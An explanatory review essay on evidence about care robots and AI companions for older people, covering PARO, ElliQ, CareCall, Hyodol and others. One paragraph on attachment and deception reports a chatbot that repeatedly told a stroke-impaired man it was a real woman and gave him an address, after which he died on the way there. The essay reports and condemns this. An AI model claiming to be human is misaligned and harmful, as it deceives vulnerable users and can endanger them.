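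The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, before, during and after a trial of three robots: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, the robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that led exercises. The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, and almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability. The study had no comparison home. Wright declared no conflict of interest.

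Wright concluded that the robots gave staff more tasks, raised costs and made the work less skilled. He told the anthropologist Jason Danely that staff had to clean, store, update and move the machines. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, Hundt (2024) adds that staff had to bring Hug to a resident before every lift, and that it was too large for some rooms and corridors. The home eventually returned the robots.

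Care workers rejected the lifting robot Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, although it should have been the easiest to accept because more than 80% of them reported back pain. In Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright says that they wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move a person "like a piece of luggage". According to Hundt's review, the robot also gave them less opportunity for the jokes and gossip that usually accompanied a lift.

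Managers see such machines differently. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 nursing-home managers whether lifting robots of this type reduce the physical burden on workers, and 87.6% agreed. The managers and the staff at Sakura could both be right, because a machine can reduce the strain on a carer and still make a resident feel like an object. Answers about workers' physical burden don't show how residents feel.

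The findings of the surveys and the ethnography are also more compatible than they seem, because the clearest benefits in the surveys came from monitoring systems, which Sakura did not try. Sakura's staff welcomed machines for work that they did not regard as care. They used iPads for their records, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners. However, Wright studied one home and robot models from the 2010s, so his findings are better evidence of why robots fail than of how often they do.

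It is hard to establish how often robot deployments fail, because a survey that asks whether a home has adopted a robot could count one that nobody uses as a success. At several other Japanese homes, Wright found substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using robots within a few months. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) cites a 2007 news report about the ifbot, a talking robot that residents liked "for about a month" before it spent most of two years in a corner. The home's director said that stuffed animals were more popular.

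### The seal and the stuffed toy

In the best-known trial of PARO, the robot seal, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia, between 2014 and 2015. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group received PARO, those in the second received an identical-looking toy with the robotic functions switched off, and those in the third received their usual care. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial.

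*How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a review of research on robot pets, describes sessions in which each resident had a robot seal or a toy for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for 10 weeks. Nobody led the sessions. Researchers filmed some of them and coded the emotions they saw.

Residents with PARO looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the toy did, but PARO did no better than the toy on other measures. Compared with usual care, residents with PARO showed more pleasure and, on video, less agitation. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the three groups. A later analysis by the same team found that PARO and the toy cost almost the same for each point of improvement in agitation.

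The toy in this trial let the researchers separate the effects of the robotics from those of having something soft to hold. Few other trials have made that comparison. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* examined 16 systematic reviews published between 2017 and 2025 and describes the comparison as consistently usual care. Favourable results from such studies may be real, but the robot's behaviour did not necessarily cause them.

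Moyle's team also measured movement with armbands. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, reports greater reductions in steps during the day (175 residents) and at night (280 residents). Researchers usually count this as a benefit because restlessness is a common symptom of dementia, but it could be a loss for a resident who enjoys walking. Armband data cannot show whether a resident moved less because she was calmer or because someone had put a robotic seal on her lap.

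Later research has narrowed the claims made for PARO:

- *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more. That study recommended PARO only for people with low to moderate agitation, which excludes many of the residents whom staff find hardest to calm.
- *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment* found four trials of PARO, all in nursing homes. Only one found a significant improvement in sleep at night.
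- *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* identified seven studies with significant effects on well-being, including three on quality of life that seemed to develop over 7 to 10 weeks.

A recent Japanese trial tested whether PARO could work with very little help from staff. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* assigned six group homes, with 85 participants, to use the seal once or three times a week for a month. PARO sat on a table in a communal area for an hour at a time, according to *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same trial. One of those colleagues, Takanori Shibata, invented PARO.

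The burden on carers fell significantly, by 3.29 points on a questionnaire, in the homes that used the PARO seal three times a week. Residents' symptoms did not improve significantly. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, and they may be right, but the results are also compatible with no effect. Every home had the seal, so the trial cannot show whether it is better than a toy or nothing. There were only six homes, so an unusually good or bad month in one of them could also have affected the result.

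Residents can ignore a robot on a shared table or walk away from it, an advantage the trial did not set out to test. A resident who cannot get up or speak clearly may have no easy way to refuse a robot that someone has placed in her arms. Watching for signs that she does not want it takes staff time. In the Canadian homes described in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, relatives, students or staff supported each session, which lasted between 5 and 30 minutes.

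### A robot with cultural knowledge

CARESSES, a project funded by the European Union and the Japanese government, tried to build norms explicitly into the robot Pepper. Its software contained information about customs and preferences in different cultures. The robot started with assumptions about what a person from a given background was likely to enjoy or find polite, then revised them as the two talked. For example, it might guess that an English resident likes tea with milk, ask her, and record that she prefers coffee.

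The project ended with a randomised trial in care homes in England and Japan, which 33 residents completed. One group spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with a robot that had the full cultural software. A second group had the same robot with a more limited version of it, and a third received usual care.

Compared with usual care, emotional well-being improved significantly in the group with the full software, and it also improved in the two robot groups combined. Loneliness fell slightly in the robot groups, but not significantly, and measures of physical health did not change significantly.

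Neither significant comparison shows that the cultural knowledge made a difference, because the trial did not demonstrate that the full version did better than the limited one. Residents may simply have enjoyed having a talking robot to themselves for two weeks.

The trial was also far too small to settle the matter. With 33 people in three groups, there were about 11 in each. A trial with *n* people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations when

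*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

With 11 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations (*d* = 1.2) or more, which would be very large for any treatment. If cultural knowledge improved well-being by a more realistic 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would have needed almost 180 people in each group to detect it. The lack of a demonstrated benefit is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

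Well-being may not be the best measure of cultural competence. A robot that addresses a retired teacher properly has done the right thing even if her score on a mood questionnaire does not change. CARESSES asked residents to rate how culturally competent the robot was, which few other trials have done. Counting mistakes would also have been useful, such as how often a resident had to correct something the robot assumed about her.

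### ElliQ in private homes

ElliQ is a talking companion robot for older people who live alone. It resembles a desk lamp with a touchscreen beside it, and its maker, Intuition Robotics, deliberately gave it no face. It starts conversations, suggests activities, tracks medicines and can offer to call a relative. New York State began a pilot in 2022, and Washington State's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, started covering the robot in 2026.

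ElliQ's designers wrote down the norms they wanted it to follow. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, a preprint led by the Hastings Center for Bioethics, analyse the company's code of ethics and description of the robot's character. According to these documents, ElliQ never claims to be human and reminds a user who seems confused that it is a machine. It limits how often it starts a conversation and encourages contact with other people. It does not try to sell anything, and it does not share data without specific permission or discuss medicines in front of a guest.

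Some of these norms are more precise than the principles in most codes. If a daughter suggests a goal, such as a daily walk, ElliQ has to present it to her mother and may promote it only if her mother agrees. Health professionals can set some goals themselves, including instructions about medicines, if the user connects ElliQ to them. The robot cannot access or manage the user's money, even when she asks it to.

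However, the preprint is about what the company intends. Berlinger and colleagues read documents, one of them unpublished, and did not observe the robot or report outcomes. Intuition Robotics employs two of the seven authors, including its chief executive, and both had worked on those documents. A medical research foundation paid for the study through a grant to three of the other authors.

Each norm could be tested in use, but a test would have to measure something more specific than satisfaction:

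| Norm for ElliQ | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| It does not let users think it is human | What users with memory problems believe it is, a week after a reminder |
| It supports contact with other people | Calls and visits before and after it arrives |
| It promotes a relative's goals only if the user agrees | How many goals users decline, and whether the suggestions then stop |
| It does not mention medicines in front of guests | Staged visits, including by someone who says nothing |
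| It shares data only with specific permission | A comparison of what it sent with what the user remembers allowing |

In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among people using ElliQ. It also reported that users interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day, six days a week, and that over three-quarters of the interactions concerned their social, physical or mental well-being.

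The reported 95% reduction in loneliness probably refers to the share of users who said they felt less lonely, not to how much their loneliness fell. That is a much weaker result, because it counts a slight improvement the same as a large one. The programme had no control group, so it could not show how many users would have felt better anyway after a few months, or with a weekly call from a volunteer instead. People who disliked the robot and returned it may also be missing from the results. The state had chosen and paid for the programme, so it had a reason to present it favourably.

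The number of interactions is even harder to interpret. Thirty interactions a day may mean that a user likes ElliQ, or that she has nobody else to talk to. If she used to ring her sister every evening and now talks to the robot instead, the figure would still suggest success. Berlinger and colleagues read the code as rejecting measures of success that put use of the robot ahead of contact with people. A count of users' calls to other people would be more informative, but New York's headline figures did not include one.

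### South Korea's dolls and telephone calls

Local governments in South Korea have given a soft talking doll called Hyodol to more than 10,000 older people, most of whom live alone. The doll looks and sounds like a young child and calls its owner grandma or grandpa. It reminds them to eat and take their medicine, responds when they stroke it, and can alert a social worker if it detects no movement for a long time.

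Evaluations have reported less depression among users, but they have mostly compared the same people before and after they received the doll. That design cannot separate the effect of the doll from the effect of the social worker who delivers it, explains it and comes back to ask questions. Those visits could matter a good deal to someone who rarely has visitors.

Hyodol and ElliQ follow nearly opposite norms on seeming human. ElliQ's designers avoided a human appearance so that nobody would mistake it for a person, whereas Hyodol's designers gave it the voice and manner of a grandchild. Hyodol owners have dressed their dolls and talked about them as family. Many of them surely know that the doll is a machine and enjoy pretending. But an owner with dementia may worry that the child is hungry or cold and feel that she has to look after it.

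CLOVA CareCall, made by the South Korean internet company NAVER, uses a large language model to telephone socially isolated people and chat about their meals, sleep and health. Municipal staff receive reports of the calls and follow up on signs of danger.

In 2023, researchers from a US university and NAVER published a study of AI phone calls involving 34 people, including users, call operators and developers. They observed group sessions and conducted interviews, but had no comparison group and did not measure health. Users found the calls comforting. The calls also reduced staff workload and gave staff a fuller picture of each person than a checklist would. NAVER's involvement is a reason for caution, though the researchers reported problems openly.

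Users asked CareCall for help it could not give. Because it chatted so freely, some expected it to do what a human caller from the council might do, such as arrange a social service. It could only sympathise or say that it was unable to help. The developers could give the model examples of suitable replies but could not fully control what it said.

Asking a lonely man how he is suggests that somebody will act on the answer. If he says that his heating has broken and hears only that this must be difficult, he may reasonably conclude that the council knows and does not care. The system has then failed to respect a norm, even if every reply was polite. It would be better to ask whether he would like a named person to call him back, but this works only if somebody has time to call.

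A follow-up study examined 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users after CareCall gained a memory of earlier conversations. People using the new version told it more about their health and liked being remembered, though some had concerns about privacy. The follow-up questions were also awkward for people with chronic illnesses, since being asked every week whether a bad knee is better soon becomes tiresome if the knee won't recover.

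Much larger programmes have published fewer findings. China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026) describes a desktop device in Tianjin that takes spoken requests for meals and other services. About 30% of one neighbourhood's 22,000 older residents, or roughly 6,600 people, have the device. The operator's chairman says each carer can now support 120 to 150 people instead of 20 to 30.

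If that is true, the neighbourhood needs about 50 carers for these residents instead of more than 250. The article treats this only as an efficiency gain and reports no outcomes for the residents. Some may get a hot lunch that nobody could have arranged before. But almost a third of respondents in the Korean survey feared fewer visits. With five times as many residents per carer, fewer visits are likely unless the device saves a lot of travel and paperwork.

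### Attachment and deception

Attachment to a robot can be a benefit, a risk or both. At Sakura, a resident with dementia whom Wright calls Ito became very fond of Paro, a robotic seal. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. According to Hundt, some staff thought Paro was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse by drawing her into a world of her own.

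Hundt argues that both the staff and the book paid too little attention to what Ito might have wanted. She may have found the common room noisy and used the seal, Paro, as an excuse to leave. If so, taking Paro away to make her more sociable could have removed a source of relief and ignored her choice. Hundt accepts that this is speculation, but so was the staff's belief that she was withdrawing. A simple test would have been to let her choose between the quiet room without Paro and company with Paro.

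Comfort from a robot may or may not depend on deception. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* (Deusdad, 2024) lists difficulty distinguishing reality from imagination, disappointment, and the right to decide among the concerns that researchers should address beforehand. A woman who strokes Paro and says she knows it is a toy has not been deceived. But if she believes it is alive and becomes distressed when the battery runs out, staff have to choose between correcting her and going along with her belief.

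The most serious reported case involved an ordinary chatbot rather than a care product. Reuters reported in 2025 that a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, had exchanged romantic messages with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. A rule against claiming to be human, like the one in ElliQ's code, is meant to prevent this kind of deception and might have saved his life.

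Smaller failures are more typical, and they often come from a rule that does not fit the person. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* quotes a German-language account of a robot that asked for blood-pressure readings and sent them straight to the nursing service. It caused too many false alarms because, as a woman involved put it, "not everyone's blood pressure is the same". There appears to be no public register of incidents with assistive robots, and products sold for lifestyle or companionship usually fall outside the reporting systems for medical devices. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to the actual number.

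### When the company stops

Many companion products depend on their maker's servers, so they can stop working while the hardware is still sound. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot for the home, went on sale in 2017. Its maker had sold its assets by the end of 2018. In 2019 the robots played a farewell message saying the servers would soon close, and some owners grieved.

In June 2024, Amazon ended Alexa Together, a subscription that let relatives check on an older person through a smart speaker. It had included a 24-hour emergency helpline, which customers then needed to replace. Aldebaran, the French company behind the NAO and Pepper robots, became insolvent in 2025, and a Chinese company bought its main assets. Care homes and researchers that had built programmes around those robots had no say in the insolvency or the sale.

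Discontinuing a product also affects norms that hardly any trial examines. A woman who has talked to a device every morning for three years may feel its shutdown as a death, and if she has dementia, someone may have to explain it to her repeatedly. Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs in 2014, and a Buddhist temple in Japan has since held funerals for hundreds of them. The owners evidently wanted a way to say goodbye that the manufacturer had not provided.

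Companies can reduce the harm to users when they close. Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money in 2024 and later released software that let owners run the robot without its servers. Before buying a robot, a care provider could demand a commitment to release similar software, a minimum notice period, and a way to export the user's reminders and stories. ElliQ's code, as Berlinger and colleagues reproduce it, includes a promise of honesty about what the robot can do but does not mention what happens if the company closes.

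### What the studies did not measure

Very few studies treat control, refusal or violations of norms as outcomes. The table lists the closest that the main ones came.

| Study or programme | What it mainly measured | Closest measure of a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, Japanese homes | Staffing, bed sores, falls | Use of restraints, as reported by the homes |
| Wright, Sakura | Work and relationships | Staff's objections, but much less about residents' |
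| Moyle's trial of PARO | Engagement, mood, agitation | Emotions on video |
| CARESSES | Well-being and loneliness | Residents' ratings of cultural competence |
| New York's ElliQ programme | Loneliness and frequency of use | None among the headline figures |
| First CareCall study | Experiences of users, operators and developers | Requests that the system could not meet |

Other research comes closer to measuring norms, but in settings less like everyday care. In a medication experiment, You and Zhou asked people how much control they felt, but the experiment used placebos and lasted a single session. The ALMI prototype has explicit rules about calling for help, which researchers demonstrated with a simulated fall. Deusdad adds that nobody has followed up on the ethical consequences of research projects after they end, when the robot is usually taken away.

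Without such measures, a good result for mood or staffing shows only that a system's average benefit outweighed its harm on that scale. If a robot improved the mood of nine residents and badly frightened the tenth, the average would still rise, and the results might record the tenth only as a dropout.

Violations may have occurred even when a trial doesn't mention them. If researchers didn't check for a problem, the trial can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. If they checked and found no cases among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which leaves a lot of doubt when the trial is small. In CARESSES, for instance, only about 22 of the 33 residents had a robot. If the robot had distressed none of them, the true rate of distress could still have been as high as about one in seven.

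What people do with a system can provide indirect evidence of whether they accept it. When staff leave a lifting machine in the corridor despite their bad backs, they probably have a serious objection to it. Continued use is less informative, because a resident may put up with a robot to please her daughter, or may not know she can send it away. Courts face the same difficulty when deciding whether a compliant resident has consented.

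Many systems already record data that could help. A companion robot's log could show how often a user said no, whether the robot then stopped, and how soon it asked again. But the log would contain only the refusals the software recognised. If a woman turned to the wall and the robot carried on talking, the log would show an uninterrupted conversation, so somebody would still have to watch some sessions or ask her afterwards.
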